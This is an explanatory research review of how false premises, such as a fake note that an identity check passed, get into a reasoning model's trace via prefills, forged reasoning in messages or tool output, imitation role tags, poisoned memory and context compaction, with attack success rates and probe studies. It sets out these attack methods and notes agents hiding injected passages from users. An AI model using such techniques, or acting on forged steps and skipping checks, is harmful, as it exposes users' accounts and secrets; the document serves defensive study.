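# False premises planted in a model's reasoning trace, and why a claim of earlier verification can go unchecked

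## Reasoning traces and how outside text gets into them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model writes partial results in the trace and bases later steps on them. A planted premise is a false statement, written by someone else, that the model may mistake for one of its own earlier steps. It can be about the world or about the model's own work. For example, a false statement that a check is already complete gives a model that accepts it an apparent reason to skip the check.

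### One stream of text

Language models read and write tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model takes in the whole sequence so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. So when a model builds on an earlier step in its reasoning trace, it rereads that step from the same sequence that holds all its other input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes that sequence as a single continuous stream of system instructions, user questions, dialogue history, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning.

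Early models had no formal way to divide the stream of text into parts. Ye and colleagues recall that such a model, given an arithmetic question, might continue with another arithmetic question, so users began writing "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts. Developers later replaced these labels with role tags, which the serving software inserts to show whether text comes from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, a tool or the model. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) give the usual order of authority, from highest to lowest, as system, user, assistant and tool output. The model should use a web page fetched by a tool as information but never follow instructions in it.

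Reasoning models have an additional role for the trace. According to Ye and colleagues, the trace is kept separate from the answer because training should make answers clean and short but leave reasoning room for dead ends and backtracking. The tag on the trace in effect marks the text as the model's own thinking, whose conclusions it should act on. That makes the reasoning role attractive to imitate. Role tags are also just tokens. Models learn in training to treat tagged text in certain ways, but nothing in their architecture forces them to.

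The problem arises mostly with agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes how the model emits a structured tool call, a framework executes it, and the result enters the model's next input as an observation. ReAct, the 2022 design behind many such agents, alternates written thoughts with actions and observations. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a standard plain-text ReAct prompt that puts all three into one slot, with only a single word at the start of each line to tell them apart.

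The harness is the program that runs this loop and assembles the model's input. Many harnesses also give the agent a scratchpad, where it stores notes outside the trace and later reads them back as its own.

### The bank assistant and its false note

Suppose a bank's support assistant is a reasoning model with access to customer records, a tool that sends a one-time code to the customer's registered phone, and a tool that displays account data. The system prompt's one firm rule is to verify the customer's identity before showing any account data. A customer writes in to ask for a balance and the latest transactions. The assistant's context contains a note that this customer has already passed the identity check. The note is false. Nobody sent a code, and the log of tool calls has no record of one. The assistant must now either send a code or show the account data.

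Whoever planted the note could have used a false fact or a false conclusion instead. A false fact could be a wrong phone number in the customer's notes, so that the code goes to the attacker. A false conclusion could be a statement that the person in the chat must be the account holder, perhaps with reasons attached. The false verification claim is that a check took place and the customer passed it.

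These differ in how the assistant can expose them. It can compare the phone number with the bank's own record, and it can rework the argument for the conclusion to find the step that fails. A verification claim is about a past event, so the assistant cannot tell whether it is true by reasoning alone. It has to look for a record of the check or run the check itself.

Research on attacks seldom sorts planted content this way, but the distinction does appear in some work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists six classes of attack on agent memory. One uses fabricated facts that read like ordinary domain knowledge, and another uses false precedents, which are invented records of successful past tasks. A false precedent is more like a verification claim, since both describe something the agent supposedly did. Most experiments on how outside text gets in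 plant commands, approvals or payment details. They show that the text can get in and change what an agent does, but they are only indirect evidence about a false note on an identity check.

### Writing in the trace itself

A direct trace edit inserts or changes text inside the reasoning trace. In a related method, the prefill, someone supplies the start of the model's output and the model continues from it. Both require control over the model's turn. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has released) on their own hardware has that control. With a hosted model, the attacker needs an interface that accepts prefills, or access to the harness that stores the trace between steps and sends it back to the model.

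Reasoning models have no special resistance to prefilled text. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) explains that special tokens mark where their reasoning begins and ends, so a prefill can be placed inside the trace instead of the answer. One strategy in that study is to claim a prior agreement with the model, which is close to claiming earlier verification.

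The false step carries the genuine tag of the reasoning role and sits where reasoning belongs, so a model that obeyed role tags perfectly would still accept it. The attack is possible when something other than the model can write in the model's turn. The provider or the harness has to prevent that, for instance by signing or encrypting the trace. At the bank, the attacker would have to be an insider or someone who had broken into the support software, and a person with that much access may well have easier ways to reach the account. The method matters at least as much for research as for attacks, because it shows what a model does with a false step once it is in the trace.

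*Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025; first posted in October 2024) includes an early experiment of this kind. The paper mainly covers a foot-in-the-door attack through tool output, in which a trivial request, such as a small calculation, accompanies the harmful one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Across four models, the average rate rose from 41.9% with an ordinary injected command to 76.4% with the trivial request added.

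To find out why, Nakash and colleagues wrote the intention to carry out the attacker's request directly into the agent's first thought. Without any harmless request, the attack's success rate averaged 87.8%. It rose from 9.3% to 95.4% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 70.5% to 77.6% on Llama-3.1. The paper's headline figure of over 95% on every model applies only when the planted thought is combined with the harmless request. They concluded that a ReAct agent does most of its critical assessment while writing the thought and seldom reconsiders an action once the thought contains it.

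This result is from an earlier period, and none of the four models was a reasoning model in the present sense. The "thought" was a line of prompted text, and another language model simulated the tools' responses. The planted sentence stated an intention, not a fact or a report of a check. But the experiment separated the question of how text gets into the reasoning from the question of what happens once it is there, as later work also does.

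### Forged reasoning in messages and tool output

Forged reasoning is text in a user message or a tool output that imitates the model's reasoning trace. An attacker can use it without being able to alter the trace itself. A user can type it directly into a message. To get it into a tool output, an attacker has to place it where a tool will fetch it, such as on a web page or in an email. This second method is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys untrusted text as if it came from a trusted source. In the bank example, the person in the chat could type a passage that reads like the assistant's own deliberation and concludes that the identity check is done. The same passage could also be in a document attached to the support ticket.

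In this case the harness correctly marks the passage as user or tool text, and under the ranking of roles the model should not treat it as its own reasoning. The passage still works when the model relies on something other than the tag, and Ye and colleagues argue that models recognise reasoning largely by its style. In one of their tests, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. A hidden command to upload the file succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When forged reasoning accompanied the command, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

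Attacks that exploit a reasoning model's style of thought go back at least to February 2025, when Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, attacked OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all since superseded. Their test set contained 50 requests for criminal methods, presented as educational. At first, o1 refused about 98% of them. When the user message also included altered reasoning based on the traces these products displayed, the refusal rate fell below 2% in some cases.

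Some parts of that result are weaker than others. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20% to 4%, a small change in a model that refused little to begin with. Kuo and colleagues also found that o1's refusals weakened with updates to the model and with the location from which they connected. Their division of the trace into two phases is of more lasting use. In the justification phase, the model considers whether it may answer, and in the execution phase, it works out how. The justification phase is effectively a check. If forged reasoning leads a model to treat that phase as settled, it has much the same effect as the false note at the bank, although Kuo and colleagues studied refusals and planted no claims about identity.

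In September 2025, Chang and colleagues tested attacks that use forged role tags. The attacker controls only what a tool returns and knows neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, plain injected text succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, and putting forged role tags in the tool output raised that to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, another such benchmark, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. Chang and colleagues suggest that models with clear, explicit role markers are most vulnerable because they have learned to treat the markers as authoritative. Grok-2, whose format has only a light separator, fits this explanation on InjecAgent, where the attack success rate rose from 16.5% to 17.7%. It fits less well on AgentDojo, where the rate rose from 6.1% to 19.3%.

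They also tried adding a short piece of forged reasoning, and its effect varied by model. On InjecAgent, it raised the attack success rate from 57.3% to 69.3% for GLM-4.5 but barely changed it for Qwen-3. On AgentDojo, it made the larger gpt-oss model slightly less vulnerable.

When tool output contains forged role tags, the failure begins before the model reads the output. The harness should keep text that can function as a role tag out of tool output. Deleting exact copies of the tags will probably not be enough, because the attack also worked with altered tags that a rule-based filter would miss.

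### Notes that the agent stores

A scratchpad puts time between the attack and its effect. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for the poisoning of agent memory, captures this in two equations. Let Mₜ be the state of the memory after session t, and τₜ the full record of that session, tool results included. When the session ends, the memory system computes

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where U stands for whatever extracting and merging the system does. Before a session, it retrieves

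cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),

the notes that bear on the user's new prompt xₜ. An attacker who alters one tool result has altered τ. The altered text can then pass through U into memory and return through ρ in a later session, after the tool result has left the context. A role tag does not survive this trip on its own. U produces notes, and unless someone has designed those notes to record provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from, they hold the content without its source.

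In the threat model of Dash and colleagues, the attacker can only place text in web pages, documents, emails or other material that the agent reads during its normal work. They cannot read or change the memory, alter the system prompt or pose as the user. The planted text must cause the agent to write to memory, determine what it writes, and be of a kind that a later session retrieves. A single successful write can keep working across sessions, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has an effect only when it is in the context.

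Agents write to memory in several ways. Some store whatever an instruction tells them to store. Others follow a standing policy to save relevant information, condense the session into memory when it grows too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and the agent that wrote and retrieved more readily was more exploitable. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for the writing step alone: assistants stored fabricated memories about the user in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. A stored memory does no harm, however, until a later session retrieves it and acts on it.

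At the bank, the assistant might open a letter attached to a support ticket on Monday and read that the customer completed identity verification by phone. It saves this claim in its notes on the customer, in its own wording and under its own heading. On Thursday somebody asks for the balance, and the assistant reads the note back. The note lacks the tool tag that marked the original sentence as outside text, so the assistant treats the claim as prior knowledge.

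A check should have stopped this before the entry was saved. Dash and colleagues found that the agents they studied typically don't validate what the model decides to save before storing it, and have no dependable way to track where an entry came from. A careful reader on Thursday would struggle to make up for that, because the evidence that the claim came from a stranger's letter is gone.

### Summaries that replace earlier context

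A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness performs compaction: it has a model summarise the earlier turns, discards most of the original text and continues from the summary. To exploit this, an attacker needs only to have written something the agent read beforehand. Any agent that runs for long enough will go through compaction, even if its user never switched on a memory feature.

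*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the deployed coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness placed the model-written summary in the position of a user message. The paper shows the consequence with a banking agent protected by Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. The user asks about spending in March. One of the transactions contains text telling the agent to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because nothing in the user's question calls for one. When the session is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request, and the new list of permitted actions contains exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

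Progent's own integrations derive the list once per session. Fei and colleagues had Progent derive a new list for each request, because with a single list the agent could finish only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% after the change. The failure is therefore partly due to this change, though a long-running agent would probably need something like it.

Plain data was harder to catch than commands. The most capable summarising models usually flagged an injected instruction as suspicious but rarely flagged an account number in an ordinary-looking notice. In one test, the user had named the account for a rent payment and a notice gave a different one. The permissions that Progent derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. A false note about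 an identity check would presumably be hard to catch too, since it gives no order and looks like the genuine notes around it.

Some harnesses lose track of where text came from even earlier. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), whose author works at the security firm Pixee, compared nine coding harnesses. Five turn the conversation into one plain string before summarising it. They mark the speakers with text labels and do not neutralise such labels in files or web pages. A forged user approval appeared as genuine in their summaries 87–100% of the time. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that outside text cannot reach, and their rate was 0%. The tests mostly ran each harness's summary prompt and conversion code on synthetic conversations, so the rates describe that step and not complete products in use.

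Codex is in the group with 0%, which is compatible with Fei and colleagues' findings because the two studies measure different things. Dabirsiaghi tests whether the summary wrongly attributes the forged line to the user, and in Codex the line often survives with a remark that it came from a document. Fei and colleagues examine what happens when the entire summary then takes the user's place and another program treats it as the user's request, which can happen even if roles were kept separate in the text being summarized.

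Could a better reader recover the lost source from the text? Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this. Suppose a system decides whether to accept a record on the basis of text alone, with no separate information about who wrote what. Write p(genuine) for the probability that it accepts the record when a legitimate source wrote it, and p(forged) for the probability when an attacker did. Then

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV,

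where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the genuine and the forged texts give to any one event. The argument is short. The decision depends only on the text, so the chance of acceptance is a function of the text with values between 0 and 1, and the averages of such a function over two distributions cannot differ by more than TV. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records perfectly, and the surrounding text gives nothing away, TV is zero and the system accepts forgeries exactly as often as real records. For the bank this means that a sufficiently ordinary false note cannot be told from a true one by reading it. The harness has to carry the source across the summary, because nothing downstream can reconstruct it.

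False approvals can also enter a summary without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran small open-weight models on synthetic office and coding tasks in which a separate ledger recorded what the agent was allowed to do. In a set of new test runs, two AI readers confirmed that 1 of 1,044 summaries from Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 from gpt-oss-20b contained an approval that the ledger did not support. Some of these summaries treated a withdrawn approval as still in force. The next instance of the agent, which starts from the summary and reads it as its own notes, sometimes acted on the false approval. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. However, Chu chose this pooled analysis after seeing the data, and no single set of runs gave a significant result. The effect was much clearer when Chu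 planted a false approval as a control. The agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs with the planted approval, and only once when filler replaced it.

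## How a model tells its own reasoning from other text

A model could use three cues to identify who wrote a step in its context. The role tag gives the official source. The wording may resemble the model's own writing or differ from it. The model may also still hold internal activity from earlier in the sequence, such as a representation of what it was about to say, and text from another source may not match it. An attacker who can only send a message or plant a document controls the wording but not the genuine tags, so the risk depends heavily on which cue the model relies on.

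### Wording and role tags

Ye and colleagues argue that models rely mainly on wording. They distinguish two ways a model might resist a command hidden in a web page. With role perception, the model identifies the text as tool output and treats it as data, whatever it says. With attack memorisation, the model refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training. Memorisation can be enough for a high score on a benchmark of known attacks, but it may not stop a new attack. They attribute successful attacks to role confusion, in which the model internally assigns text to the wrong source and gives it the authority of that source.

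The forged reasoning was designed to test role perception. If a model identifies a passage as the user's, it should examine the argument and reject a bad one, but if it mistakes the passage for its own reasoning, it may continue from the conclusion without checking the argument.

For the chat test, Ye and colleagues used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, and six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. For each request, a separate language model wrote a passage in the target model's reasoning style, concluding that policy allowed an answer. The researchers sent each request and its passage once, in a single message. When they sent the requests alone, the attack success rate was 4% or less for every model. With the forged reasoning, it exceeded 80% on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models.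 The attack also worked on three models from other developers, with success rates from 74% on MiniMax-M2 to 92% on GLM-4.6. Most of these models now have successors, and the researchers expect further training to teach models to spot this format, but they doubt that it will remove the cause.

Forged reasoning had a similarly large effect in their agent test, which hid a command to upload a file of secrets in 100 Wikipedia pages. They tested each page once with the command alone and once with forged reasoning added. A judge model counted any attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed. In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent first noted that it must not upload secrets but then followed the forged reasoning.

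Ye and colleagues tested whether the argument in the forged text mattered by replacing it with nonsense, such as justifying an answer on the grounds that the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. The attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. They also tested whether the style mattered by having a language model rewrite each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

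The rewriting result is more informative. A model that accepts any policy stated to it, no matter who states it, would fall for the green shirt, but it should also fall for the rewritten passages, and the models here mostly did not. However, a rewrite can change more than style, such as how firmly a passage commits to its conclusion. A finer test on gpt-oss-20b changed one feature at a time. Turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard prose lowered the success rate from 61% to 26%, replacing the single most typical phrase lowered it to 42%, and changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%.

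### Reading the role from hidden states

A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it misidentifies a text's source or identifies it correctly and follows the text anyway, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal states. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which later computation uses. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from hidden states. Training one on real conversations would not have worked here, because text in the reasoning role also sounds like reasoning, and the probe could have learned to detect that style instead of the role tag.

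Their role probes avoid this by keeping the text constant. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They ran all 1,250 sequences through the model and recorded the hidden states of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. Random filler text evened out the passages' positions. At each layer they then trained a linear classifier to predict which tag surrounded a token. The classifier learns a weight vector w and an offset b for each role, and gives role r the probability

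P(r | hₜ) = exp(w_r · hₜ + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · hₜ + b_s),

where hₜ is the hidden state at token t and the sum runs over all the roles. Since every passage appears under every tag, its content cannot help the classifier. Only the effect of the tag on the hidden states can. They define

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ),

the probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role, and define Userness, Toolness and so on in the same way.

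They then applied the probes for gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's answers were at 5% or below. With all tags removed, the reasoning still averaged 83% (82% in the paper's appendix). When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

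Those figures describe one conversation on one model. A larger test covered 200 conversations on each of four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Users' messages averaged 84% to nearly 100% Userness under the correct tags, and 76% to 88% when the researchers put them in tool tags. Toolness never exceeded 20%. The tag therefore had a small effect. This test measured users' messages and the models' answers, not their reasoning, so the evidence that style outweighs tags for reasoning comes mainly from gpt-oss-20b.

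Cues besides style can affect the role that the probes read. A plain statement that a passage comes from the user raises its Userness. For the system role, position matters most, at least on gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% on the system role, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that, inside the model, sounding like reasoning and carrying the reasoning tag are the same thing. Their measurements show something slightly narrower, which is that style shifts a text's hidden states along the direction that a linear probe associates with the tag. The model could still hold a separate record of the tag that the probe does not detect, and use it in some situations. If Ye and colleagues are right, though, training a model to distrust reasoning-like text would risk making it distrust its own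 reasoning, which looks the same.

### From confusion to compliance

In the chat attacks, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning in the same test. The versions in ordinary prose averaged 29%. Ye and colleagues pooled the 626 attempts from both versions and grouped them by CoTness. The attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. The probe measures CoTness before the model starts its reply, so it could in principle serve as a warning.

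This increase partly repeats the result of the rewriting experiment, because the rewritten passages presumably make up most of the low groups and the originals most of the high ones. Anything else that the rewriting changed would therefore produce a similar pattern.

A further experiment on agents is less open to this objection. The researchers placed the same malicious command in 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. Some framings explicitly labeled the text as the user's, which might have raised success for other reasons, but a logistic regression that controlled for the claimed role still gave Userness a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). A rise of ten percentage points in Userness therefore multiplied the odds of success by about e^0.6, or 1.8.

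That experiment concerns commands the model mistakes for the user's, not steps it mistakes for its own. In both experiments, the researchers changed only the text and then measured the hidden states. Changing the hidden states directly would be a stronger test of whether the confusion itself causes the model to comply.

### Imitation tags inside a document

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, found that tags can matter a great deal. In the second of their two studies, an agent in an isolated test network had to summarise a business document that contained a planted passage. The passage was meant to make the agent either open a remote connection through which secrets could leave the machine or carry out the several steps needed to insert a backdoor into a code repository.

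The targets were two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 (230 billion parameters) and GLM-5.2 (750 billion). For each goal, the researchers tested three versions of the passage: instructions in a user's voice, reasoning in the style of MiniMax-M2.5, and reasoning in the style of GLM-5.2. Each version appeared with and without reasoning tags. They ran every combination 50 times, for 1,200 runs in total, then read every transcript and counted only attacks that the agent completed.

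| Planted passage | MiniMax-M2.5, remote connection | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, remote connection | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax reasoning, with tags | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax reasoning, no tags | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM reasoning, with tags | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM reasoning, no tags | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| User's voice, with or without tags | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

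On MiniMax-M2.5, the same text in the model's own style succeeded about five times as often with tags as without. GLM-5.2 was much less vulnerable. Given its own reasoning with tags, it opened the remote connection in 8 of 50 runs and never produced a backdoor. One run is 2% of the total, so the small figures are weak evidence. The effect of tags clearly depends on the model. The researchers' other study, which tested short generic passages on three different models, also found this.

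This result is consistent with the finding that style outweighs tags, because the two papers vary different tags. Ye and colleagues changed the genuine tags that surround a whole message, while Illendula and colleagues kept those and added imitation tags inside the document. An attacker controls both the imitation tags and the wording, so the MiniMax result is another case of a forgeable cue overriding the genuine tags. It is also evidence against the idea that style alone determines whether a model treats text as its own reasoning, since text in MiniMax's own style but without imitation tags succeeded in only 8% and 10% of runs.

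If the harness lets imitation tags become the model's real marker tokens, even a model that identified its reasoning strictly by tags would mistake the passage inside them for its own.

The comparison between styles is harder to interpret. To obtain reasoning in a model's own style, Illendula and colleagues openly asked the model to do the malicious tasks and copied the trace it wrote, which also contains the model's own plan for the task. They acknowledge that this may confound the result. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed its own trace because of the style, or because the steps were the ones it would have chosen. Reasoning from GLM-5.2 differs in both style and plan.

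The version in a user's voice also differs because it presents the task as a security exercise and contains no deliberation. It failed completely, which shows that the request alone was not enough, but the result doesn't show which feature of the reasoning made the difference. A better test would rewrite one model's plan in the other model's style. The comparison between tags and no tags avoids this problem because the text stays the same.

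The style of the passage also affected what the agent told its user. In their final answers, agents nearly always mentioned instructions written in a user's voice. They usually left out reasoning-style text, whether or not the attack succeeded. When GLM-5.2 read MiniMax reasoning aimed at the remote connection, its final answer did not mention the passage in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without. Omitting the passage does not prove that the model mistook it for its own reasoning, since an agent can ignore a passage and not report it. Either way, the user would not learn of the attempt.

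### Recognising prefilled text

A prefill puts the false text in the model's own turn, under a genuine tag. If the style also matches the model's, only a mismatch with what the model was going to write can expose the text. Anthropic's introspection experiments, first released in 2025, tested whether models can notice such a mismatch.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He prefilled their answers with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether they had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

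They could have worked this out just by seeing that "bread" did not fit the sentence. To check, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a pattern of activity associated with a word to the model's hidden states. When he added the pattern for "bread" during the sentence, before the prefilled word, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding another word's pattern, or adding the "bread" pattern after the prefill, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

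Lindsey ran 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in other Claude models. He stresses that this kind of introspection is highly unreliable. A single out-of-place word is also a much easier case than a plausible sentence about an identity check.

A follow-up looked for such signals in open-weight models. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions,

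H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. In Llama-3.1-70B, both the model's own text and the assistant tag lowered entropy, each independently of the other. The version of the model without post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no such preference for its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

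Training also changed how much this recognition depended on tags. In OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, the first stage of post-training produced the effect only inside the assistant's turn. The next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, extended it to the user's turn and to text without tags. Differences in training might explain why imitation tags helped so much more against MiniMax-M2.5 than against GLM-5.2, although nobody has tested this.

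Lower entropy on its own text does not mean that a model can report who wrote a text. G. and Lindsey found a separate mechanism for such reports in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model open questions, such as one about any food it chose, and prefilled the start of its answer with text about a particular food. They then asked the model whether its answer had been prefilled. In the five topics where it reliably detected the prefill, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

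Next, they replaced the stored activity at the user's question with activity from a question about that particular food. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete. This suggests that the model compares its intention with the text only when it is about to report on a prefill. If so, a model may never make the comparison unless someone asks. They used simple prompts and do not know how the mechanism behaves in an agent whose own text alternates with tool output and documents.

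Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer passages, including altered reasoning. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as "indie games or blockbusters?", and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven paraphrases. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer and asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. It did best on altered reasoning, detecting 95% of cases with the most favourable prompting. But Claude does not accept prefills in its real reasoning trace, so the altered reasoning was in a visible imitation of one.

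A model can also resist an inserted argument without identifying it as foreign. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of the cases with altered reasoning. Across all models, this resistance was almost uncorrelated with detection (r = 0.08), and the two depended on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it more often but did not consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

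Neither protects much against a false note at the bank. The assistant is less likely to detect a note that imitates its style well, and it has no settled preference about whether a particular customer has passed a check.

Models also seldom mention replaced text unprompted. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue conversations containing a replaced assistant turn, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on it. In coding transcripts, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Leftover formatting from the test software also influenced the answers. Some apparent recognition therefore comes from superficial clues that an attacker might remove, or that a real attack would never contain.

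Harmful content is another such clue. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. They prefilled the start of a compliant answer, let the model finish it, and asked whether the model had meant to say that. Where the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed an average of 25.3% of the answers as intended. The researchers measured recognition as

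Δ = P(claim | control) − P(claim | prefill),

the difference between how often a model claims its natural answers and how often it claims the prefilled ones. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters showed a clear gap. The largest was 74.1 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B.

Much of this gap came from the models' training to refuse. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the hidden-state direction associated with refusal from six of the models, the gap almost disappeared. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the three larger Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether the answer was natural or prefilled. A model that recognises foreign text mainly because it is harmful would probably miss a routine sentence about a completed identity check.

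### Which cues remain at the bank

The cues that could expose the false note at the bank depend on how it entered the trace. If the customer types forged reasoning into the chat, the genuine user tag is the best evidence against the note, though the experiments on gpt-oss-20b suggest that a convincing style can outweigh the tag. If an insider edits the trace directly, the tag marks the note as the model's own reasoning, and a careful insider can also match the style. The only remaining cue is a mismatch between the note and the model's internal state, and models report such mismatches unreliably and rarely unless prompted.

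It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models. The role probes covered four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2 are larger, but Illendula and colleagues measured only their behaviour. The work on prefills that examined model internals used open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters and Claude models whose sizes Anthropic has not published. If models do rely on forgeable cues, one remedy is to mark the role in a way that text cannot imitate. Role embeddings, for example, add the role directly to the model's internal representation of each token.

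The assistant wrote the note it saved on Monday in its own style, but the claim in it came from a stranger's letter. A better sense of authorship would not help here, because even a model that judged authorship perfectly would recognise the note as its own.

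## Why a model builds on earlier steps instead of checking them

A model that correctly recognises a step as its own can still check it. Whether it checks the step depends on how it produces the next one and on what it learned in training.

### What the next-token formula leaves open

The probability that a language model gives to a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Let q be the question and the rest of the context, s₁, …, sₖ the steps in the trace so far, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ the steps still to come, and a the answer. The probability of everything that remains is then

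P(sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ, a | q, s₁, …, sₖ) = P(a | q, s₁, …, sₙ) × ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

where the product runs over i from k + 1 to n.

The formula has no term for who wrote s₁ to sₖ. If an insider at the bank replaces s₂ with a false note, the note appears in every factor where s₂ did, and the model computes the rest the same way. Role tags and wording can still indicate who the author is, but they are part of the text, and their influence depends on training.

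Each step a model generates depends on the earlier ones, so the model can accept a false step, but it does not have to. A step that rejects an earlier one depends on it just as much as a step that uses it. After "17 × 6 = 92", the model could carry 92 forward or recalculate. Both continuations have some probability, and training determines which is more likely.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal reason to expect a model that learns by imitation to accept earlier steps. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show only the expert's choice and what was in the box. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box chosen. In the records, the prize is always in the chosen box, so P(θ = a | a) = 1.

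Now the model must choose a box without the expert's knowledge. It picks one at random, applies the same formula to its own choice, and concludes that the box is certain to hold the prize. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), and gives the true probability, P(θ = a | do(a)) = P(θ = a) = 1/2, because a choice made without knowing θ carries no information about it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the argument to language models, which can treat text they have generated as evidence for things they never observed.

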